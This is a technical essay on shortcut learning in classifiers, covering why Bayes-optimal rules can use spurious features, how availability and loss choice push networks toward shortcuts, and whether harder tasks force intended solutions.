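The ideal rule gives each input its most probable label under the training distribution. If the input consists of a core feature c and a shortcut feature s, the rule picks the label y with the highest P(y | c, s), regardless of which feature the analyst intended it to use.

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The lowest average log loss that any rule can reach with c alone is the conditional entropy H(y | c), a measure of how uncertain the label remains once c is known. With both features it is H(y | c, s). Adding s therefore lowers the best achievable loss by

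H(y | c) − H(y | c, s) = I(y; s | c).

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is never negative, and it is zero only if P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) for the combinations of c and s that occur. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, prove a general version for every strictly proper loss, meaning a loss that is lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Under such a loss, dropping some features does not change the best predictor's average loss exactly when those features are independent of the label, given the ones that remain. Tanaka and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that adds information during training, so under their definition a perfect learner always uses it.

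If only the number of errors matters, s must also change the best guess for some inputs. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes an example in which it does so for a great many. A model has to sort coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green so that colour predicts the label better than shape does.

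Suppose that shape is right 75 per cent of the time and colour 85 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When shape indicates "low" and colour indicates "high", the odds of "high" are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, which makes it 65 per cent likely. The ideal rule therefore follows colour in every conflict and so ignores shape. It scores 85 per cent in training and 15 per cent if the colours are later reversed, while a rule based on shape scores 75 per cent both times. If colour were right only 60 per cent of the time, the ideal rule would follow shape in every conflict. Using colour would still lower the log loss, because the rule should be 82 per cent confident when the two agree and only 67 per cent confident when they disagree.

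The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia X-rays, because the rate of pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent at the NIH. Suppose an image shows cloudiness that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia is about 72 per cent for an image from Mount Sinai and about 6 per cent for one from the NIH. The best answer for two identical pairs of lungs is therefore pneumonia at Mount Sinai and no pneumonia at the NIH, and a network that ignored the hospital would make more mistakes on these images.

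### A worked example with two noisy features

Artificial data makes it easiest to see how much accuracy a perfect learner gains from a shortcut and how much it later loses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generate examples with a label y of +1 or −1 and two features drawn from normal distributions with variance 1. The mean is yμ_c for the core feature and yμ_s for the shortcut.

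A classifier that uses only the sign of one feature is right with probability Φ(μ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To be right 90 per cent of the time using the core feature and 85 per cent using the shortcut, it needs μ_c = 1.28 and μ_s = 1.04.

Let μ be the pair of means and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the noise. Comparing the probability of the observed features under each label shows that the ideal rule adds up the features with weights

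w = Σ⁻¹μ

and answers with the sign of the total. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives the same weights, up to a factor of two, and notes that they include features whose relation to the label changes between environments. Any rule of this form has an accuracy of Φ(m/d), where m is the average of the total for examples labelled +1 and d is its standard deviation.

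If the noise in the two features is independent, the weights are simply the means, 1.28 and 1.04. Then

m = 1.28² + 1.04² ≈ 2.72 and d = √2.72 ≈ 1.65,

so the accuracy is Φ(1.65), or 95.0 per cent. The shortcut has added five points.

Now let the shortcut's relation to the label reverse in deployment, so that its mean becomes −yμ_s while the noise stays the same. The weights are fixed, and the shortcut now counts against the right answer:

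m = 1.28² − 1.04² ≈ 0.57 and d ≈ 1.65.

The accuracy falls to Φ(0.345), or 63.5 per cent. The core feature alone would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

In Hermann and colleagues' data, the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6, so they tend to err together and the shortcut adds less. The weights are now proportional to

μ_c − 0.6μ_s ≈ 0.66 for the core feature, and

μ_s − 0.6μ_c ≈ 0.27 for the shortcut,

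a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. In training, m ≈ 1.12 and d ≈ 0.85, which gives 90.7 per cent. On reversal m falls to 0.57 and the accuracy to 74.9 per cent. The table adds the milder case in which the shortcut stops indicating the label at all.

| Rule | Training | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Ideal rule, independent noise | 95.0% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
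| Ideal rule, noise correlation 0.6 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 74.9% |

With correlated noise, a perfect learner gains less than one point from the shortcut in training and loses 15 on reversed examples. Its objective includes the gain but not the loss, because reversed examples don't occur in training. Whether using the shortcut is a mistake depends on how often they occur in deployment. With independent noise, the ideal rule beats the core feature alone if fewer than about 16 per cent of deployment cases are reversed. With correlated noise, the limit is just under 5 per cent.

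The ideal rule can also give no weight to a feature that predicts the label well. With a noise correlation of 0.6, this happens to a shortcut that is right 78 per cent of the time on its own. Its mean is exactly 0.6 times that of the core feature, so it adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. An analyst therefore cannot tell from predictivity alone whether the ideal rule uses a feature.

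Since some reliance on the shortcut is optimal here, Hermann and colleagues do not count all of it as a fault in the network. They measure how closely the network's answers follow each feature, then subtract the same measure for the ideal rule. The difference belongs to the learning gap.

### Counterexamples and unlabelled data

Adding a few counterexamples to the training data does not close the specification gap. If the shortcut were reversed in 20 per cent of the training examples, it would still be right 71 per cent of the time, and the ideal rule would still use it. With independent noise, the shortcut becomes useless only when reversed examples are as common as ordinary ones. Zech and colleagues created this kind of balance by giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate.

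A reversed shortcut still contains information. A learner that knew about the reversal could change the sign of the shortcut's weight and score 95.0 per cent again. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that a model can sometimes discover the new relation without any labels from the new setting. In the example with independent noise, let the core feature supply provisional labels, which are right 90 per cent of the time. If the shortcut is right with probability p, the two features agree on a share

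0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

of the new examples. After a reversal they agree on 22 per cent, which gives p = 0.15 and exposes the reversal. The method requires that the features be independent once the label is known, and that someone has already worked out which feature is the stable one. A single training distribution does not contain that second piece of information.

### When the core feature settles the label

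If the core feature fully determines the label, a shortcut adds no further information about the label. As *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out, the best rule for the training distribution is then also the best rule for any other distribution in which the core feature determines the label in the same way. Yet networks with standard training still rely on shortcuts in such cases.

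Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, believe that most datasets labelled by people are of this kind. A person who labels a photograph of a cow looks at the cow, not the grass. They allow for rare exceptions, such as a blurred object that the labeller must identify from its background. If they are right, the specification gap is small for most photographs, and networks' dependence on backgrounds is largely a failure of learning. Their view is plausible for sharp pictures of animals, but less so for X-rays, where signs of disease can be ambiguous, or for a network that receives a smaller or noisier image than the labeller saw.

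Even a core feature that determines every label leaves some answers open. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, c and s are each 0 or 1, the label always equals c, and s usually agrees with it. Consider the rule that answers 1 whenever

c + 0.5s ≥ 0.75.

The rule is correct for all four combinations, so it fits the training data as well as a rule that uses only c. But if s takes the value 2 in deployment, the rule outputs 1 even when c is 0. The planetary orbits are a similar case, since an ellipse and Newton's law fit them equally well. When rules tie like this, the training data are consistent with the intended solution but give no reason to prefer it.

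A rough test for a specification gap is whether a model must lose accuracy on the original distribution when it stops using the shortcut. In Tanaka and colleagues' study of optimisation algorithms, a model that received only the order of the values reached an R² of 0.66 on both the original and the stretched problems, while the model that relied on scale reached 0.85 on the original ones. Adding stretched problems to the training data also lowered performance on the original ones, by up to 0.31. But BERT relied much less on word overlap after extra training and did about as well as before on MultiNLI, which suggests that the overlap rule was not part of the best solution there. The test is rough because it compares trained models, which may all be far from ideal.

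### Patterns that people cannot see

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the best-known attempt to show that ordinary photographs contain regularities that nobody intended a network to use. Their analysis starts from two definitions. For labels y = ±1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

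E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a faint pattern of pixels has an average strength of +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its sign predicts the class correctly 97.7 per cent of the time, yet a change of 0.02, too small to notice, turns a typical value for one class into one for the other. The formula Σ⁻¹μ gives this pattern a very large weight because it divides the mean by the variance.

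To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each image slightly so that a standard network mistook it for a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. They made two versions of this dataset. In the first, they chose the target at random, so the visible content of the images had almost no relation to the labels. In the second, the target depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A new network that learned only the visible content of the second version would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong.

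They trained new networks on each version and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

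Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of dataset, keeping only the features used by a network they had trained to resist small changes to an image. A network trained on this dataset in the ordinary way was accurate and also fairly resistant to such changes. The training images therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes, even when the training method stays the same.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple linear classifier on the random version using only features that small changes could not overturn. It scored 23.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, so the alterations must have carried some robust information. When trained on the version with fixed targets, the same kind of classifier scored 6.8 per cent, below chance. The lower figure of 43.7 per cent, from the fixed-target version, is therefore better evidence for patterns that people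 cannot see.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial change uses a predictive pattern. Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task, and these changes almost never fooled a newly trained network. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network scored under 3 per cent on the correct labels and over 70 per cent on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible content. With standard adversarial changes, which kind of pattern had more influence depended on how Nakkiran measured the size of a change. Under one measure, the new network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one (33.2 against 27.3 per cent), and under the other it gave the correct label less often (23.7 against 40.4 per cent).

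In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer the suggestion that the new networks merely copied the old one through its labels. They argue that copying could have produced good results on real photographs only if the copied features predicted the real classes. This is a sound answer, but it means that the experiment finds only patterns that some trained network had already learned.

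Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later questioned how useful these patterns are. They trained networks on images that contained either robust or non-robust features, using several training methods, and compared the results with training on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks that learned from labels reached 64.5 per cent of the natural-image accuracy when trained on non-robust images. The figure was 7.4 per cent when networks first learned without labels by matching altered copies of an image, and 14.1 per cent when they first learned by removing noise. Robust images gave between 77 and 88 per cent under all three methods. The non-robust patterns seem to be useful for little besides predicting the labels, as one would expect of a shortcut.

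These experiments show that the invisible patterns predict the label, but not that they add anything to what is visible. Even a redundant feature can predict the label very well, so the experiments don't show that the *best* rule for photographs uses these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe artificial data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists, although standard training finds a fragile one.

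Calculating the best rule requires knowing the distribution that the images come from. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, fitted statistical models to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new, realistic images from the models so that they could calculate the best rule exactly. They found that its vulnerability depends on an asymmetry between the classes. If the images of one class hardly vary in some direction while those of the other class vary a lot, a tiny step in that direction makes the second class far more probable, and the best rule correctly changes its answer.

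Richardson and Weiss built this asymmetry into images of male and female faces. An average change of 0.9 on their scale, which people could hardly see, was then enough to fool the ideal rule. Without the asymmetry, fooling it took a plainly visible change of 3.3. Invisible patterns can therefore belong to the specification gap, but they don't have to, since convolutional networks were still easy to fool on all 15 datasets for which the ideal rule was robust.

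### Which premise fails

According to step 1 of the five-step argument, a network must use the regularity R to perform reliably. This is false of the training distribution when there is a specification gap, because the data contain another regularity that also predicts the label. On the coloured digits, the best rule ignores R. Training can then select perfectly for performance, as assumed in step 2, and still produce a network that does not use R.

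How far step 1 fails depends on the network's score. In the Gaussian example, no rule based on the shortcut alone can be right more than 85 per cent of the time, so a network that scores 92 per cent must also be using the core feature. To infer this for a real dataset, an analyst needs to know the highest score a model could get without R, and experiments usually give only a lower bound on it. The classifier that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI got 67 per cent right, so a model with that score need not have used the premises, and a better hypothesis-only classifier might have scored higher. Ilyas and colleagues' altered images show that a network can reach 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 mostly without visible content, but they don't show that it could reach 95 per cent.

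A score above that limit supports step 4, that the network uses R, but it does not support step 5. With independent noise, the ideal rule gives the core feature more weight than the shortcut and could not reach 95.0 per cent without the core feature. Its accuracy still falls to 63.5 per cent when the shortcut reverses, although the core feature is as reliable as before. An analyst could redefine the task as prediction on the training distribution, but then the regularities that explain success at it would include the shortcut.

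## When training misses even the best rule for its data

A network can use a shortcut more than the best rule for its training data does, so an analyst who listed every regularity in that data, shortcuts included, still could not tell how much the trained network relies on each one.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues explain this excess by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. The ideal rule depends only on the information the features carry about the label, so availability does not affect it.

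To vary the two properties separately, they started from the two features with correlated noise in the earlier worked example, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. The core feature was again right 90 per cent of the time, and they varied the shortcut's predictivity up to the same level. The network does not receive the two numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

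where each w is a random direction of length 1 and each α is an amplification. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but no more informative, because its noise grows along with its signal. Availability can also vary through nesting, in which a feature passes through several layers of a fixed random network before it enters the input. The feature is still recoverable, but the trained network has more layers to undo.

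After training, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_c and z_s. With the network's decision ŷ coded as 0 or 1, and n as the number of combinations, they calculated

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ).

This is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature and 0 for one that follows both equally. The shortcut bias is then

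bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal rule.

If the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time, the ideal rule's weights give it a reliance of about −0.67 on this grid. A network that used both features equally would have a bias of 0.67, so a positive bias means that a network uses the shortcut too much, but not necessarily more than the core feature.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on a shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks with only linear units had little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Nesting had a similar effect, as networks relied more on the feature that had passed through fewer layers.

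Some of these tests amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature, which may be far more than natural features differ. An experiment with smaller ratios used images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. The circle covered up to five times as many pixels as the square. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle the larger it was, although both shapes were equally predictive. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

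### Birds, backgrounds and smiles

Waterbirds is a standard dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. Hermann and colleagues made versions in which the type of bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. If the background matches 90 per cent of the time and the two features' errors are independent, then when the features conflict, the odds are 11 to 1 that the bird is right, so the ideal rule for someone who can recognise both is always to follow the bird. ResNet-18 did not always do so, and as the background became more predictive, its accuracy on birds in mismatched scenes fell much more than the ideal rule's.

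The same thing happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Networks trained to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive" relied more than the ideal rule would on whether the person was smiling.

Hermann and colleagues conclude by elimination that the background and the smile must be more available than the core features, since predictivity cannot account for the networks' excess reliance on them. Their argument compares the networks with a rule that is given the features, whereas ResNet-18 had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 images. "Attractive" is even harder to learn, because no definite visual feature corresponds to it.

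The next experiment is more informative, because Hermann and colleagues chose changes they expected to make the background less available. They enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the scene, removed its colour, blurred it or added noise. Networks trained on the changed images relied more on the bird. Some of these changes may also have reduced the background's predictivity, since a scene with most of its patches missing contains less information about whether it shows land or water. Enlarging the bird partly avoids this problem, but it also makes the bird easier to recognise.

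### A theorem about very wide networks

Hermann and colleagues also tried to explain mathematically why nonlinear networks have a bias that linear ones lack. They studied two-layer networks with a very wide first layer. Training such a network is roughly equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another.

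For each feature i, let aᵢ be its amplification and μᵢ its average value in the positive class. Let ζᵢ be the sensitivity of the network's output to a small change in that amplification. In a linear network, |ζ₁| and |ζ₂| are always equal, so there is no availability bias. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero,

sign[(|ζ₁| − |ζ₂|)(a₁ − a₂)] = sign[(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)].

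A value of +1 means the network is biased towards the more available feature, and −1 means it is biased towards the less available one. If the features are equally predictive, the value is +1 whenever their amplifications differ. With the averages used earlier (1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut), the network is biased towards the shortcut when the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's.

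The proof assumes a very wide network and noise with a small covariance, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. If the noise is small compared with the averages, both features predict the label almost perfectly, so the theorem covers little of the trade-off between a reliable feature and an available one. The formula also gives only the direction of the bias. The difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative, so it may be too small to matter. The experiments, which used much more noise, are better evidence that the bias is substantial. Hermann and colleagues call the bias inevitable in such nonlinear networks, but an approximate result about two layers cannot establish that.

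### When the core feature is always right

Linear classifiers can also depend on shortcuts, even when a core feature determines every label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) tries to explain why this happens in tasks that seem easy enough to solve without shortcuts.

Suppose a classifier sorts cows (y = +1) from camels (y = −1) using two numbers, c for the animal's shape and s for the background. Its output is the sign of w_c c + w_s s, and its margin on an example is y times this sum. Many pairs of weights may classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent on log loss, run for long enough, approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

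Let c be 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and let s be 2 for grass and −2 for sand. Most cows are on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. The cows then require

w_c + 2w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1,

and the camels require the same by symmetry. The shortest solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. It ignores the background, however rare the exceptions are.

Now suppose the few cows on sand have very distinctive shapes, with c = 4, and likewise the camels on grass, with c = −4. The second condition becomes 4w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1. The classifier that uses only shape still needs w_c = 1, but the shortest solution is now w_c = 0.4 and w_s = 0.3. Its length is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so it leaves twice as much room around the boundary as the shape-only classifier.

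| Cow | c | s | Margin using shape only | Margin of the max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass, in training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| On sand, in training | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary shape, on sand, new | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Both classifiers are perfect on the training data, but the max-margin classifier classifies an ordinary cow on sand as a camel, even though shape still predicts the label perfectly.

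Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a geometric skew. It can arise without any real difference between cows on grass and cows on sand, because a small group is likely to contain fewer difficult cases. On handwritten digits, they found that the max-margin classifier needed larger weights as the number of training images grew. They do not prove why, but they suspect that larger samples include more of the rare, difficult images. Classifying only the exceptions by the core feature therefore takes smaller weights than classifying everything by it, and the shortcut can classify most of the rest.

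They also prove how much this matters. Let r be the length of the core-feature weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed for all the examples. If the shortcut takes the values ±1 and is independent of the core feature within each class, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. When r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

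Even without a geometric skew, training can leave some reliance on the shortcut because it stops long before it reaches the max-margin classifier. In the earlier case, all cows have the same shape. If s is now ±1 and the background matches the label in a share p of the examples, the first training step raises the weights on shape and background in the ratio 1 to 2p − 1, or 1 to 0.8 if p is 0.9. As the loss falls, the steps get smaller, so they correct this only slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a statistical skew. They prove, for a closely related loss, that the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

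In this simple case, the weight on the background levels off near ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 when p is 0.9, while the weight on shape keeps growing. The weight on shape is always larger, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the kinds of images in its training data. A background more extreme than any in training could still cause an error.

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that did not. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating images does not move any example closer to the boundary, and the ideal rule stays the same because the original image still determines the label. Yet networks trained on the repeated images were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, a learning gap that appeared on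 both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

### Memorised exceptions and the choice of loss

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* describes a linear classifier that fails even though one of its inputs is the label itself. Another input is a shortcut that is ten times as large and matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and the other 298 are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right. On data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, the classifier's accuracy was below 40 per cent, worse than guessing.

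The classifier used the shortcut for the ordinary examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Because the shortcut is so large, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so using it keeps the weights small. Memorised noise does not help with new examples, and the classifier got only about 30 per cent of new exceptions right. It had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, although people often blame this kind of failure on networks having more weights than examples.

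The result doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues' theorem that linear networks have no availability bias, because their analysis uses squared error and the full distribution of the data, with no noise inputs to memorise. Under those conditions, amplifying a feature tenfold leads to a weight a tenth as large, and the predictions stay the same. A method that favours small weights, however, favours the amplified feature because it needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

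If large margins are the problem, a different loss might help. Log loss (cross-entropy) keeps falling as margins grow, so training can reduce it by making confident answers more confident. The alternatives in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* discourage margins above a certain size, for example by penalizing the square of the output. In the linear example, if a classifier has fewer weights than training examples and the same margin on all of those examples, it must use only the core feature.

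The paper tests four such losses on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA in which gender is the shortcut and the task is to recognise blond hair. It measures accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. With ordinary log loss, this accuracy was 70.8 per cent on Waterbirds and 72.8 per cent on CelebA. With the four losses, it rose to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent on Waterbirds and between 79.4 and 82.8 per cent on CelebA. These are averages over only two runs, but all four losses helped on both datasets.

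The photographs, labels and ideal rule were the same for every loss, so an analysis of the task could not have predicted which networks would depend more on the background. Step 2 of the five-step argument treats training as selection for performance, but the choice of loss affects which rule training selects, even among rules that perform equally well on the training data.

But controlling margins cannot remove every shortcut. In the example of the cows with distinctive shapes, the max-margin classifier already has a margin of exactly 1 on every training example, and it still uses the background. The proof that equal margins lead a classifier to use the core feature assumes that this feature is equally strong in every example. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear networks trained on clustered data. As the penalty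 on large outputs increases, the classifier approaches the one that minimises squared error, and that classifier can still give the features of the largest clusters too much influence.

### What a network learns first

Networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which is one reason some features are more available than others. A patch of blue is easier to extract from an image than the outline of a duck, because a weighted sum of pixel values can detect it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training as finding only a minimal set of features that solves the task, and proposes retraining a network while blocking the main directions in its weights so that it has to learn other features. Simplicity explains why a network learns the shortcut first, but not why it fails to learn the core feature later.

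In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show how early success with a shortcut can hold back later learning. In their task, each input is a long list of values that are either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither alone helps predict it. The third value is a shortcut that usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

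LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained on fresh random batches, so memorising past examples does not help it. The shortcut correlates directly with the label, and the network's response to it grows exponentially. Once most examples have large margins, they contribute little to further training, and the XOR feature stays weak. They prove that, after about as much training as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions as the list of inputs gets longer.

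The theorem requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare, so ignoring them barely lowers average accuracy. The learned rule can therefore be nearly as accurate as the ideal one in training and completely wrong wherever the shortcut fails. If the exceptions remain a constant share of the data, preliminary results suggest that the network eventually learns XOR but retains the shortcut. Some shortcut learning may therefore result from stopping training too soon.

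Li and colleagues, who define a shortcut by comparing pairs of features, use evolutionary game theory to study how the competition between the core feature and the shortcut ends. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies. One strengthens a part of the network that detects the core feature, and the other strengthens a part that detects the shortcut. A strategy's payoff is how much it reduces that example's loss. More examples adopt a strategy when its payoff is higher, and a few switch at random. The core strategy can have the highest payoff when all the examples use it, but the shortcut strategy is safer when the examples are split between the two.

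In this model, the shortcut strategy takes over in the long run if every training step uses the whole dataset. If each step uses a small random batch, the core strategy takes over, because some batches happen to contain mostly examples that use it. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and found that the examples' gradients grouped by colour after training on the whole dataset, and by digit after training in batches of 128. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10 per cent with the whole dataset and 98.06 per cent with batches, but this small difference does not directly measure reliance on colour.

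The model assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features and that each example allows only these two strategies, with fixed geometric relations between them. The finding that batch size matters is more convincing than the prediction that one strategy completely displaces the other. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was also trained on random batches, though large ones, and still learned the shortcut, so random batches don't always prevent shortcut learning.

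### Measuring availability before training

Availability explains a network's choice of feature only if researchers can measure it without looking at that choice. Otherwise, "the network used the background because it was more available" just restates that the network used the background more than the ideal rule would.

In artificial data, the experimenter sets availability in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an exact condition for a linear model in which the core feature has strength β_c and always matches the label, while the shortcut has strength β_s and matches it in a share α of examples. The model favours the shortcut early in training if

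β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

A shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. The left-hand side combines strength with predictivity, so it predicts which feature has the advantage but does not measure availability alone.

For images, one simple measure is the share of pixel variance a feature accounts for, which can be calculated without any training. In their coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that colour accounted for 25.43 per cent of the variance and digit class for 16.61 per cent, and networks did learn colour first. But a single comparison is weak support for the general rule, and the digit became the dominant feature later in training.

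Lim and colleagues propose a measure that also takes account of the network. If K is the network's tangent kernel on a set of images, and g lists the labels that a feature would give them, then

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

which is high when the network can learn those labels quickly. On digits with a patch in the corner, it rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 49. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true ones. But Lim and colleagues found those shortcut labels by inspecting the predictions of trained networks, so this part of the test was not a prediction. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

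The best evidence that availability can predict a network's choice comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule costs L bits to describe, and its errors and uncertainty cost a further D bits per label, so with N examples the total is

L + N·D.

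A simple shortcut has a small L, and a more predictive core feature has a small D. The core feature becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

(L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

If it costs 6,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues estimated L by shuffling all but one feature in the training data and measuring how much data networks needed to learn the remaining feature. They then predicted when networks trained on the complete images would switch from one feature to another. The images were handwritten digits with informative colours and, in some tests, small watermarks. Across different levels of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

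Their results also show that more data can have opposite effects on the two gaps. As the number of examples grew, networks switched from the simple colour shortcut to the shape of the digit, which narrowed the learning gap. But where a complicated set of watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, still more data led the networks to use the watermarks, which brought them closer to the ideal rule but further from the intended solution.

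This method requires training, but not on the task whose outcome it predicts, so it makes a real prediction. It works because the researchers knew the candidate features and could shuffle each independently. In ordinary photographs, features overlap and nobody has a complete list of them. Availability depends on the network as well as the image, since a deeper network can have a larger bias on the same data. Researchers can therefore use availability to explain a network's choice between features they have already identified and measured. When they discover a shortcut only from a trained network's mistakes, calling it highly available doesn't explain why the network used it until they have measured its availability in some other way.

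## Whether harder tasks force the intended solution

A defender of constraint-based explanation can accept that networks take shortcuts but argue that a task is too easy if a network can succeed at it by using texture or background, and that a hard enough task could be solved only in the intended way. The contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions, is the best-developed version of this defence.

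### What makes one task harder than another

Cao and Yamins support the principle with a thought experiment. One network has to sort real photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Another only has to tell two geometric shapes apart on plain grey backgrounds, which it could do by detecting a corner, counting dark pixels or checking one well-chosen spot. Far fewer methods work for the photographs, so two systems that sort them successfully are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins conclude that neuroscientists should study difficult, realistic tasks from the start, because a simplified task may have many dissimilar solutions.

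They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. If S(A) and S(B) are the sets of systems that solve each task, then

S(A) ⊆ S(B).

The harder task, A, therefore has no more solutions than B, and Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. But it limits only the number of solutions, and a smaller set can be more varied. Suppose that 100 networks solve the easy task, 90 of them in one way and ten in another. Two networks picked at random have about an 82 per cent chance of working in the same way. If the harder task rules out 80 of the 90, the remaining 20 are evenly split, and the chance falls to about 47 per cent.

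The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. A system that names objects may be unable to judge depth, and vice versa, so neither task is harder. Even the thought experiment doesn't clearly fit the definition, because an ImageNet classifier has no output for "square". If the classifier relies on texture, it might do badly with plain shapes even after someone added the right outputs.

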